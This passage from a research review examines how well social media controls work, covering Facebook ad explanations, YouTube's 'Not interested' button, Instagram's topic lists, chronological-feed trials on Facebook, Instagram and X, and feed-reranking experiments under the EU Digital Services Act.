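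Most of the 222 topic-related ads in the last round also came with generic explanations. A user who had marked "See less" for parenting and then got a daycare ad would typically learn that the daycare wanted to reach adults in America, which gives them nothing to change.

### When the advertiser no longer chooses

The most likely reason these explanations are so empty is that advertisers now use Facebook differently. Until recently, a company selling diapers might have targeted people aged 25 to 40 who were interested in parenting. In 2022 Meta introduced Advantage+ audiences, an option that finds buyers without detailed instructions, using records of past purchases and sign-ups, people's browsing, and how similar users have responded to ads. The diaper company can now ask for adults in the United States and let Meta choose which of them see the ad.

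Castleman and Korolova attribute Facebook's shift to automated targeting to several pressures. Apple's privacy rules for apps reduced the data Facebook received from advertisers. Legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads made detailed targeting riskier, and Facebook withdrew thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. Automated targeting let the company keep promising advertisers that it would reach the right audience.

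Both of Facebook's tools were built around the older method. The advertiser part of the panel shows only what the advertiser chose. When the advertiser chooses almost nothing, that part may show only "This company wants to reach adults in the United States," which is true but useless to the user. "See less" blocks an interest category that the diaper company no longer needs. Unless Meta also passes the user's request to the model that delivers ads, the model can still select the diaper ad because the user resembles other people who bought diapers.

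This remains a hypothesis about what happens inside Meta. The company doesn't publish how many advertisers use Advantage+, and the panel doesn't show it, so Castleman and Korolova couldn't distinguish automated targeting from broad audiences that advertisers chose by hand. They also had no measurements from before 2022 to compare with.

An earlier case suggests that the gap between the two promises existed before Advantage+, which then made it matter for more ads. Northeastern University's *Time to turn off Facebook's digital fire hose* recounts how, in 2021, the Polish civil liberties group Panoptykon and the computer scientist Piotr Sapiezynski studied the ads of one Facebook user with a history of anxiety about health. According to EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups that includes Panoptykon, switching off sensitive interests limited what advertisers could select but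 didn't affect Facebook's own profiling or ad delivery. One user's feed can't show how common this is.

### Four platforms under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to tell people the main reasons they are seeing each ad. *A Year Under the DSA*, published in early 2026 by Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, compares how four platforms do this. It uses 48,511 explanations that volunteers in Germany collected through a browser extension. Most came from Facebook and went back to 2017. For the comparison, the team drew 3,500 explanations from each platform, dated September 2024 to March 2025, and sorted their phrases by type.

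They called a phrase precise if it gave a specific value, such as "aged 18–24", and broad if it only named a kind of reason, such as "your activity". The right-hand column below combines two of their categories.

| Platform | Phrases with specific values | Phrases about demographics, place or time |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 65% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 89% |
| X | 76.8% | 69% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | 78% |

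Facebook's near-perfect precision score is consistent with the Princeton results because the studies use different standards. "People aged 18 and older who live in Germany" is precise by the standard of Benzaamia and colleagues but generic by that of Castleman and Korolova. Only 8% of the Facebook phrases concerned interests or past behavior, compared with 33% on Instagram, although the researchers warn that their extension captured Facebook's panel incompletely. A regulator who checked only for specific values would give high marks to explanations that give people almost no information about why an ad reached them in particular.

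The platforms also differ in whom they hold responsible. On Instagram, 56% of phrases appeared under the heading for the advertiser's choices and 33% under the heading for the user's activity. On X, 89% of phrases referred to the advertiser and none to X's algorithm. YouTube didn't indicate who had made the choice in 84% of cases.

In 2017, Facebook's explanations attributed the targeting entirely to the advertiser and often identified the source of the data, such as the user's profile. The 2023 redesign made it clearer who decided what by separating the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences. But it summarized those inferences as topics, such as having interacted with ads about travel, and was less specific about where the data came from.

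To check the accuracy of explanations, the team studied YouTube ads triggered by search terms, running the same 60 searches from four new profiles with different privacy settings. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. The explanations listed search terms as a reason for the profile with personalization and search history turned on, but only the time of day and general location for the other three, including one that wasn't logged in. Since the ads and searches were the same, YouTube probably used the search terms in every case, which would mean the profiles with more privacy got less complete explanations. Eleven ads is a small sample.

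European law also requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of their ads so that outsiders can check them. Benzaamia and colleagues compared the explanations people saw with the archive entries for the same ads. Of the targeting attributes users had seen, 46.5% were missing from Google's archive and 28.9% from X's. Meta's archive contains only age, gender and location, so interests and uploaded lists never appear. On X, one user's explanation listed an interest in data centers, while the archive listed keywords such as "laptop computers".

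Google's archive also failed a direct test. The researchers bought a YouTube campaign in France, selected only the location, and let Google's software find the audience. The archive then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's choices. Google may well have used the last two itself. If so, an investigator looking into discrimination would blame the advertiser for Google's choices.

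The researchers could match only 189 YouTube ads to a single archive entry each, and they found no entry for 48% of the Facebook ads they looked up. When an explanation and an archive disagreed, they usually couldn't tell which was wrong. Their findings are strongest where they had bought the ad or controlled the account.

### Who wants an explanation, and who can find the settings

Lee and colleagues (2023) studied when people want to know why they saw an ad. For four weeks, 60 participants used a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on the web and surveyed them about a few each day. Participants wanted an explanation for 1,281 of 4,251 ads, or 30%. That figure is weak evidence of how many people would open a panel unprompted, since the researchers drew attention to each ad and paid for each answer.

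Surprise was the best predictor of whether someone wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of how unexpected an ad seemed roughly tripled the odds, and creepiness raised them by about half. Personality and general attitudes to privacy and security made no clear difference after controlling for people's reactions to the ad.

In interviews, 36 of the participants gave their reasons. Many wanted to test a theory, for example that a device had listened to a conversation, or that Netflix had sold their viewing history to YouTube. Others wanted to know how an advertiser had learned where they lived. An age range and a country can't answer these questions. People who want an explanation tend to want the history of a piece of data, including who collected it and who passed it on, and Facebook's panel has become vaguer about this.

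Some people wanted explanations they could act on. One man hoped to find out which data lay behind an ad so that he could delete it, and another wanted to stop an ad without having to hunt for the setting. But a number of people had given up, and didn't want explanations because companies are "gonna do it anyways". Low use of the panel can therefore mean that people don't care, that they already have a good guess about why they see an ad, or that they don't believe an explanation would change anything.

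In *Less is Not More*, Im, Wang and colleagues studied the next step, finding the control. Of the 110 Facebook users in their 2022 experiment, 90% had never seen the Ad Topics page, which contains "See less". One route to it went through the profile picture, "Settings & privacy", "Settings", "Ads" and "Ad Preferences". For four groups, a browser extension added shortcuts to participants' own Facebook pages, either in each ad's menu or in a box at the top of the feed. Some shortcuts led straight to a particular setting, and others to the general settings pages. A fifth group used Facebook unchanged.

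Participants then had three tasks: reduce ads on a topic, stop ads based on their activity elsewhere on the web, and find a company that had targeted them through an uploaded list. Direct links helped with all three. The uploaded list was the hardest task. Only 5 of the 22 people using the ordinary Facebook (22.7%) found the right setting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had direct links at the top of the feed (63.6%). For reducing ads on a topic, direct links cut the median number of clicks from 16 to 11. Participants found the longer menus as usable as the shorter ones, so Facebook can't easily argue that more direct controls would overwhelm people.

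The researchers had told everyone what to look for, so even the results for the ordinary version of Facebook probably overstate how often people find these settings in daily life. People who found a setting didn't always use it correctly. Of 50 people who reached and clicked the switch for data from other companies, five seem to have turned the tracking-based ads on by mistake. One saw "Not allowed" and pressed it to forbid the practice, but it was already forbidden, so the click allowed it. Of the 52 who found the page about uploaded lists, only 18 could identify a company that had used one.

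Better placement would help most with a control that works. If "See less" removes only some of the ads on a topic, a shortcut will bring more people to a control that only partly works, and may also make them more confident in it. Participants with the box at the top of the feed thought Facebook was more likely to respect their ad choices than participants with shortcuts in the ad menu did, though neither group differed clearly from people using the ordinary site. The extension changed only where the links were, and Facebook handled everyone's choices as before.

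## YouTube's "Not interested" button

YouTube viewers can turn down a recommendation in four ways. They can choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from the video's menu, dislike the video, or delete it from their watch history. Two research teams tested all four within about a year of each other and got seemingly incompatible results. "Not interested" was the least effective option in one test, preventing 11% of unwanted recommendations, and the most effective in the other, removing 88%.

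### Volunteers with an extra button

The 11% comes from *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla. According to its methods chapter, *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every video YouTube recommended. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "Not interested". In the fifth, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button, which let the researchers measure how often people give feedback without it.

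Between December 2021 and June 2022, the extension collected data on about 568 million recommendations to 22,722 people, 6,147 of whom rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. One volunteer, for example, rejected a list of scary twist endings in horror films and later got a list of scary opening scenes. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their answers estimated the rest.

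Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the study's web summary, compares each signal with the placebo. "Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations, against 12% for "Dislike", 29% for deleting the video from the watch history and 43% for "Don't recommend channel".

Bad recommendations were fairly rare. Mozilla's results chapter, *Meager and inadequate*, gives a model estimate of about 2.3% of pairs in the placebo group. If the 11% reduction holds for all pairs, someone who rejects a video with "Not interested" can expect 20 or 21 similar videos in the next thousand recommendations instead of 23. With "Don't recommend channel", it would be 13. These estimates are rough because the percentages come from the pairs the assistants judged, and the researchers chose most of those pairs to include many likely matches.

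"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest signal to check because its intended effect is clear. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with 0.1% among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". So the signal mostly worked, but blocked channels still appeared occasionally. Some people may have returned to a blocked channel through a search, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

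TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports a YouTube spokesperson's objection that the study's researchers had misunderstood the tools, which act on a particular video or channel and don't stop a whole topic. The objection has some merit, and Mozilla had itself conceded that one rejection needn't suppress everything similar. But a viewer can't learn this from the words "Not interested". Mozilla recommended that YouTube name buttons after what they do, for example "Block future recommendations on this topic".

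### Accounts trained on one topic

The 88% figure comes from *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), which used sock-puppet accounts. The researchers chose four topics that some viewers might want to avoid: the alt-right, militant atheism, and left-wing and right-wing politics in the United States. They defined each topic with lists of channels, mostly from earlier research.

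In August 2022, 140 new accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, for up to half an hour per video. The researchers call this the "stain" phase. In the "scrub" phase, each account repeated a single strategy 40 times. An account assigned to "Not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from its topic, and refreshed the page. If there was no such video, it only refreshed. Control accounts only refreshed the page each time. Before and after each phase, the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten in the sidebar beside a playing video.

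As expected, after watching, videos on the topic made up 20% to 37% of homepage recommendations, depending on the topic. "Not interested" then cut the share from 18% to zero for the alt-right, from 42% to 2% for atheism, from 26% to 2% for the political right, and from 28% to 10% for the political left. The 88% is the average of these four declines.

Five accounts tested the button on each topic, so the result is based on about 200 homepage recommendations before scrubbing and 200 after. I calculate from the percentages that 57 of the first 200 were on topic, compared with 7 of the second 200. Over the same period, on-topic recommendations to the control accounts rose from about 52 to 68, so the topics weren't becoming less common on their own.

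These results are also relevant to YouTube's reply to Mozilla. "Not interested" removed videos from channels where the accounts had never pressed it, so after enough presses it does affect recommendations on a topic. "Don't recommend channel" made the blocked channels almost disappear, but other channels on the same topic kept appearing.

None of the strategies made a significant difference in the sidebar. For accounts using "Not interested", about 60 of 200 sidebar recommendations were on topic before scrubbing and 62 after. Liu and colleagues always measured the sidebar beside the same video, which belonged to the topic the account was trying to escape. They concluded that the current video probably influences the sidebar more than anything the viewer did earlier.

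### Why one test found 11% and the other 88%

Much of the gap comes from where the two teams looked. Mozilla's percentages combine the homepage and the sidebar, while the 88% covers only the homepage. If we combine the two for the sock puppets, the number of videos on the topic falls from about 117 to 69 out of 400. That is a drop of 41%, which accounts for more than half of the difference between 88% and 11%. This calculation gives both places equal weight, which may not match how people use YouTube. Mozilla also found that the buttons worked slightly better on the homepage than in the sidebar.

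The accounts also used the button very differently. A sock puppet could press "Not interested" up to 40 times in one sitting, always about the same topic. Volunteers who used it at all averaged about five rejections over the whole study, not necessarily on related videos. YouTube also had to weigh each volunteer's rejection against everything else that person had watched. Meta (2022) described a similar problem with Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which give its engineers far fewer data points than likes do.

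The two teams also defined unwanted videos differently. The sock puppets had no preferences, so the researchers could declare a whole topic unwanted and have the accounts stop watching it. Mozilla had to infer what people didn't want from the videos they rejected. Someone who rejects one Fox News clip may still want to watch others, but Mozilla would count the next similar clip as a bad recommendation. Some of the recommendations it counted as bad were probably welcome, and a good control wouldn't remove those.

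Mozilla's study could have underestimated the effect of the signals it tested, because people in the placebo group could still use YouTube's own buttons to improve their feeds. It could also have overestimated the effect if volunteers for a study of YouTube's failings are unusually careful about what they watch after rejecting something.

None of this fully explains why "Not interested" came last in one test and first in the other. "Don't recommend channel" did best in Mozilla's data even when the researchers looked only at videos from other channels, so its advantage doesn't come only from removing the blocked channel's videos. My guess is that a single press of "Don't recommend channel" is a strong signal, while "Not interested" is a weak one that adds up with repeated presses. An experiment that varied the number of presses could test this, but neither team ran one.

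Mozilla's result is the better guide for someone who presses the button now and then. The sock-puppet tests show roughly what a very persistent person could achieve on the homepage in an afternoon, but not how long the effect would last, because each account existed for less than six hours. Mozilla followed people for months and found no significant change in the buttons' effect over time, although bad recommendations became rarer in every group. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a sock-puppet test of TikTok, make the related point that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still fall well short of what users expect.

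### How many people use it

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube. They kept the 274 who passed three attention checks and weighted their answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users in the United States. The table combines the survey results with those of both tests.

| Control | Know it exists | Have used it, among those who know | Users' rating, 1 to 5 | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Topic videos removed from homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
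|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 | 43% | 49% |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 | 12% | 30–45% |

The range for "Dislike" covers two strategies: disliking a newly recommended video (30%) and disliking one the account had already watched (45%).

Users rated "Don't recommend channel" highest and "Dislike" lowest. This is close to Mozilla's ranking, but Liu and colleagues note that it contradicts their own audit, in which "Not interested" did best. Real users may experience the conditions that Mozilla measured. But users can also notice a missing channel more easily than a topic that has become rarer, which could raise the rating of "Don't recommend channel" regardless of its effect.

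About 44% of people didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Of the 56% who did, 82.8% had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations, which is about 46% of everyone. This estimate is probably a little high, because the researchers asked only people who had encountered unwanted recommendations whether they had used the button. As a rough check, 122 of the 274 people, or 45% before weighting, rated the button from their own experience of using it.

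Multiplying 46% by 88% gives about 40%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of unwanted videos the button removes across all users. The 46% counts anyone who has ever pressed the button, perhaps once, years ago, while the 88% comes from pressing it up to 40 times in a row. Using Mozilla's 11% in place of the 88% lowers the result to about 5%, which is not a real measurement either. The people who press the button may also be those with the most unwanted videos, or with the ones that are hardest to remove, and the 88% excludes the sidebar.

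Usage records suggest that regular use is much lower than 46%. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyzes a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in which about 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one video. The median user in the dataset had watched 4,623 videos. Mozilla's volunteers had a more convenient button and had signed up for a study about feedback, but a sixth of them never saw the button and only about a third of the rest used it.

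People give more feedback when it's easier to do. YouTube's menu takes at least two clicks, as Mozilla noted, and the extension needed one. People who saw the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When the researchers left out anyone with more than 50 submissions, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. This exclusion is slightly awkward because the button itself may push people over the limit, but that would tend to hide its effect. The extra button didn't reduce the number of videos people watched, so YouTube couldn't easily object to it for that reason.

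### Editing topics and typing requests

The YouTube buttons in these tests are all limited because viewers have to see an unwanted video before they can reject it. Some platforms now let people state what they want in advance.

Meta began testing Instagram's version, "Your Algorithm", in October 2025 and soon opened it to all users in the United States, the trade site Social Media Today reported. An icon above Reels, the app's short videos, opens a list of topics the user is predicted to like. Users can add or remove topics, or tap one to see examples of the videos it covers. Instagram extended the feature to its main feed in June 2026, but *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that people can't use it to get more posts from the accounts they follow.

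Facebook has a similar list. Since October 2026, its users have also been able to type what they want in ordinary language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

Like Facebook's Ad Preferences page, these lists show users what the system has inferred about them and let them change it. That helps only if the ranking software responds to the list. Facebook's "See less" setting for ads also worked by topic, and it left many related ads in people's feeds.

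Meta says that when someone adds an interest, Facebook gives that topic extra weight in ranking for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). If a user adds woodworking but keeps watching celebrity gossip, woodworking videos may appear less often once the extra weight runs out, and the user may never find out why.

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Meta appears to have published a test of "Your Algorithm". There was little independent research on Instagram's recommendations even before the feature arrived. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) noted that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts, and found that audit results go out of date quickly. This is a reason for caution about the YouTube tests too, since all of their data is more than four years old.

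There are no public figures on uptake either. Social Media Today predicts that most people will ignore the feature, as they have ignored earlier settings. In June 2026, Instagram was testing new ways to reach the list to make the feature easier to find, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, complained that the tests didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

Researchers could test these tools with the methods they used on YouTube, either with sock puppets or by giving some volunteers a placebo list that accepts their edits but doesn't send them. The same methods would suit similar features on YouTube, Threads and X.

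Typed requests would be harder to test than topics. Researchers can count cooking videos, but to learn which videos satisfy a request for "something calmer in the evening", they would have to ask the person who typed it, preferably without revealing whether the platform had received the request.

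## Experiments that switched people to chronological feeds

Editing a list of topics or typing a request adjusts a platform's ranking without removing it. The strongest control that large platforms commonly offer is a switch to a non-profiled feed, which is ordered without the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This feed usually shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. EU law now gives users of the largest platforms a right to a non-profiled feed, and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen endorsed chronological feeds before anyone had publicly tested them on a large scale.

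Switching people to a chronological feed can change how much they use a platform, what they think about politics, and whether they like their feed. Results for one of these outcomes may not support conclusions about another. For example, people may spend less time on a chronological feed because it is worse, or because they already wanted to spend less time there.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

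Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues ran the largest test, which *Science* published in 2023. They randomly assigned consenting users to keep their usual feed or get a chronological one for three months around the US presidential election. The media writer Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. Meta researchers worked on the project, but the company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the text.

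According to the project's summary of its results, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people with the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the usual feed.

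The content changed too. The percentages in the "change" columns are relative to the usual feed.

| Type of content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed people more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Its content was more civil but less trustworthy, so it is hard to call the feed better or worse overall.

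After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on how far apart people were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarization), or what they knew about politics. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why. Three months may be too short, the platforms may have already influenced people's attitudes years earlier, or people may get most of their political information elsewhere.

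### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trial only switched people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switches in both directions. The researchers could do this without the company's help because X users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one.

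The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch, while others could keep the feed they already used. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The table compares those who stayed with those who switched.

| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, moved to algorithm | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, moved to chronological |
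|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning on X's feed algorithm made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. Turning it off had no significant effect on either. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

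Sample size doesn't explain why switching the algorithm on and off had different effects. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching to the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index, a small effect. If switching it off undid this, the index should have fallen by about the same amount. Instead, it rose by 0.02, with a plausible range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 based on the published p-value. More than three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment, so a reversal would have been easier to detect.

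Their explanation starts with the posts from strangers that X's algorithm mixes in. A browser extension recorded the posts some participants saw, or would have seen, on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while those from news organizations were 58% less common.

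Some people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists they saw there. The activists' posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks with the algorithm, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

People who had started with the algorithm had presumably been adding accounts in this way for months or years, and they kept their list of followed accounts when they switched it off. This would explain why their opinions did not change, and it may explain the Facebook result too. It also limits how much control the switch gives users. Chronological order ends the ranking, but users would have to go through the accounts they follow and drop some to undo its earlier effects.

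This part of the evidence is weaker than the main result. The researchers could see which accounts people followed for only 2,387 participants, and just 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. People's initial feeds also weren't randomly assigned. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a stronger desire for control, could account for some of it.

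The rightward shift may not occur elsewhere. It came mainly from Republicans and independents on one platform in one summer, and a feed that amplified both sides equally might not cause it.

### Objections to the trials

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook changed its usual feed during the Meta trial, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. After the November 3 election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper in *Science* didn't mention them. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

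This affects the finding that chronological feeds contain more untrustworthy content. If the 24% drop had applied throughout the trial and only to the usual feed, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of that feed without the drop, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed, at about 4.4%, would then have contained 28% more instead of 69% more. That correction is too large, because the emergency changes covered only a little over half of the trial. The calculation is also rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Still, it suggests that the chronological feed would have had more of this content even in a normal year.

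The effect of the emergency changes on the attitude results is less clear. If Facebook's normal ranking makes people more hostile than the election version did, the trial compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and could have missed a benefit of switching. Guess's team acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports a companion experiment in which cutting what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on their attitudes, even among those who had been seeing a lot of it. But the comparison group was also subject to the emergency measures, as University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes, and the researchers counted only sources that Meta had already identified.

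The second problem is that both trials changed the feeds of only a small minority of users. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* explains that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Whatever the algorithm showed those friends could reach the participants secondhand. Platforms also influence what people write. If angry posts get more attention, users may write more of them, and these will also appear in chronological feeds.

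*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials can't capture society-wide effects like these and should be combined with observational studies. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate what would happen if everybody switched to a chronological feed. In its model, the switch lowers engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though engagement rises in about a third of the months. Users' attention also spreads more evenly over the accounts they already follow. The model doesn't let users discover new accounts, so it leaves out the process Gauthier and colleagues consider most important.

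Chronological feeds are also biased toward whoever posts most often. On X, news organizations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones, probably in part because newsrooms post all day. Users may welcome the extra news, but the same bias favors spammers and people who comment on everything. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that Facebook's stock of possible posts, including every post in every group a person has joined, makes sense only with some ranking. It concludes that a chronological feed is therefore not a reasonable alternative. That goes too far, since the conclusion relies partly on people spending less time on the site, which doesn't show that the feed is worse for them.

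Finally, these trials assigned people to feeds at random. Their results are a fair guide to what would happen if a platform or a law made chronological order the default, but a poor guide to how an optional switch affects people who seek it out. Those people may follow fewer accounts, or choose them more carefully, and so get a better chronological feed than the average participant did. They may also find it harder to keep that feed, because Meta's apps have returned people who chose it to the ranked one, which led to a lawsuit in the Netherlands.

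### Whether people prefer chronological order

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with its algorithm than with a chronological feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether users also liked the algorithm's posts more. In February 2023 the team collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the ten posts that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the unlabeled posts in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one.

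Readers preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one by 0.06 standard deviations, which is close to no preference. For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24), and left readers with a lower opinion of that side.

The extra time people spend with an algorithmic feed is weak evidence that they find it better. But Milli's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging 20 posts one by one in a survey isn't much like scrolling.

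The team also tested a third ranking, made up of the ten posts, out of about 20, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own party went down, while hostility toward the opposing party stayed about the same. Giving people the posts they ask for may make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided.

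Some people have already chosen chronological feeds by joining Mastodon, a network whose main feeds work that way. Most of the people interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) preferred chronological feeds. One liked seeing exactly what she had missed while she was away. But some missed having an algorithm put the most relevant posts first.

### Reranking feeds and letting people choose

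A platform can also keep personalized ranking but change what it favors. Researchers can now test such changes from outside the platform, using a browser extension that intercepts a person's feed and reorders the posts before they appear.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used an extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved the highest-scoring posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.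 People who saw fewer also felt less angry while scrolling, and people who saw more felt angrier, but these effects had worn off by the final survey.

The team found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but its estimates were imprecise, so a modest loss of engagement is quite possible. For example, the group that saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group.

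In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings against the normal one from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

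Attitudes improved slightly and effects on engagement were mixed, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The gain in attitudes is fragile because the effect was small (0.03 standard deviations), significant only at the 5% level, and one of ten outcomes the team had planned to test. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

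These two experiments give better evidence than the chronological trials that a feed's ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents. They don't test user control, because the researchers picked the rankings. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants didn't notice that anything had changed.

Studies in which people choose their own feeds are smaller and mostly measure satisfaction. Many of them use Bluesky, where users can add feeds made by outsiders. According to *Paper Skygest* (2026), Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed maker's software, which returns a ranked list of posts, and Bluesky doesn't limit what the list contains. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of creating such a feed. People either described what they wanted on their own or answered an interactive interview that pointed out gaps and borderline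 cases in their description. They significantly preferred the feeds from the interview, which suggests that people find it hard to describe the feed they want in a plain text box.

In *Alexandria* (2025), people reordered their feeds by picking values they wanted to see more or less of. Many said this eased their frustration at having so little say, and they liked seeing the result immediately. This fits the earlier finding that people need a way to check what a control has done.

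Offering people control can also make posts seem more hostile to them. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (2026), people rated identical posts after only some of them had been offered a filter. Those who opted for filtering rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it did. In a follow-up, showing people only positive posts raised the hostility ratings further. The paper's explanation is that the offer raised expectations, so people read more critically. Platforms that add a filter and then ask users how toxic their feeds are could therefore get misleadingly bad ratings.

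No large trial has yet tested the tools that platforms already provide while letting people decide for themselves how to use them. Gauthier (2026) registered one on Instagram, *Curating your Feed*, in July 2026. A randomly chosen group learns how the app's built-in tools shape the feed and is encouraged to use them, and about six weeks later the team measures what all participants see and think. Because the encouragement is assigned at random, the researchers can estimate the tools' effect on people who use them because of it. For example, if encouragement raised use of the tools by 20 percentage points and cut unwanted posts by two points on average, the cut among those extra users would be about ten points. This assumes that the encouragement doesn't change how people behave on Instagram in any other way.

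## What the EU Digital Services Act requires of recommender systems

Since August 2023, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has required the largest platforms operating in the European Union to offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling. This requirement applies whether or not trials show that people benefit from having a choice of feed.

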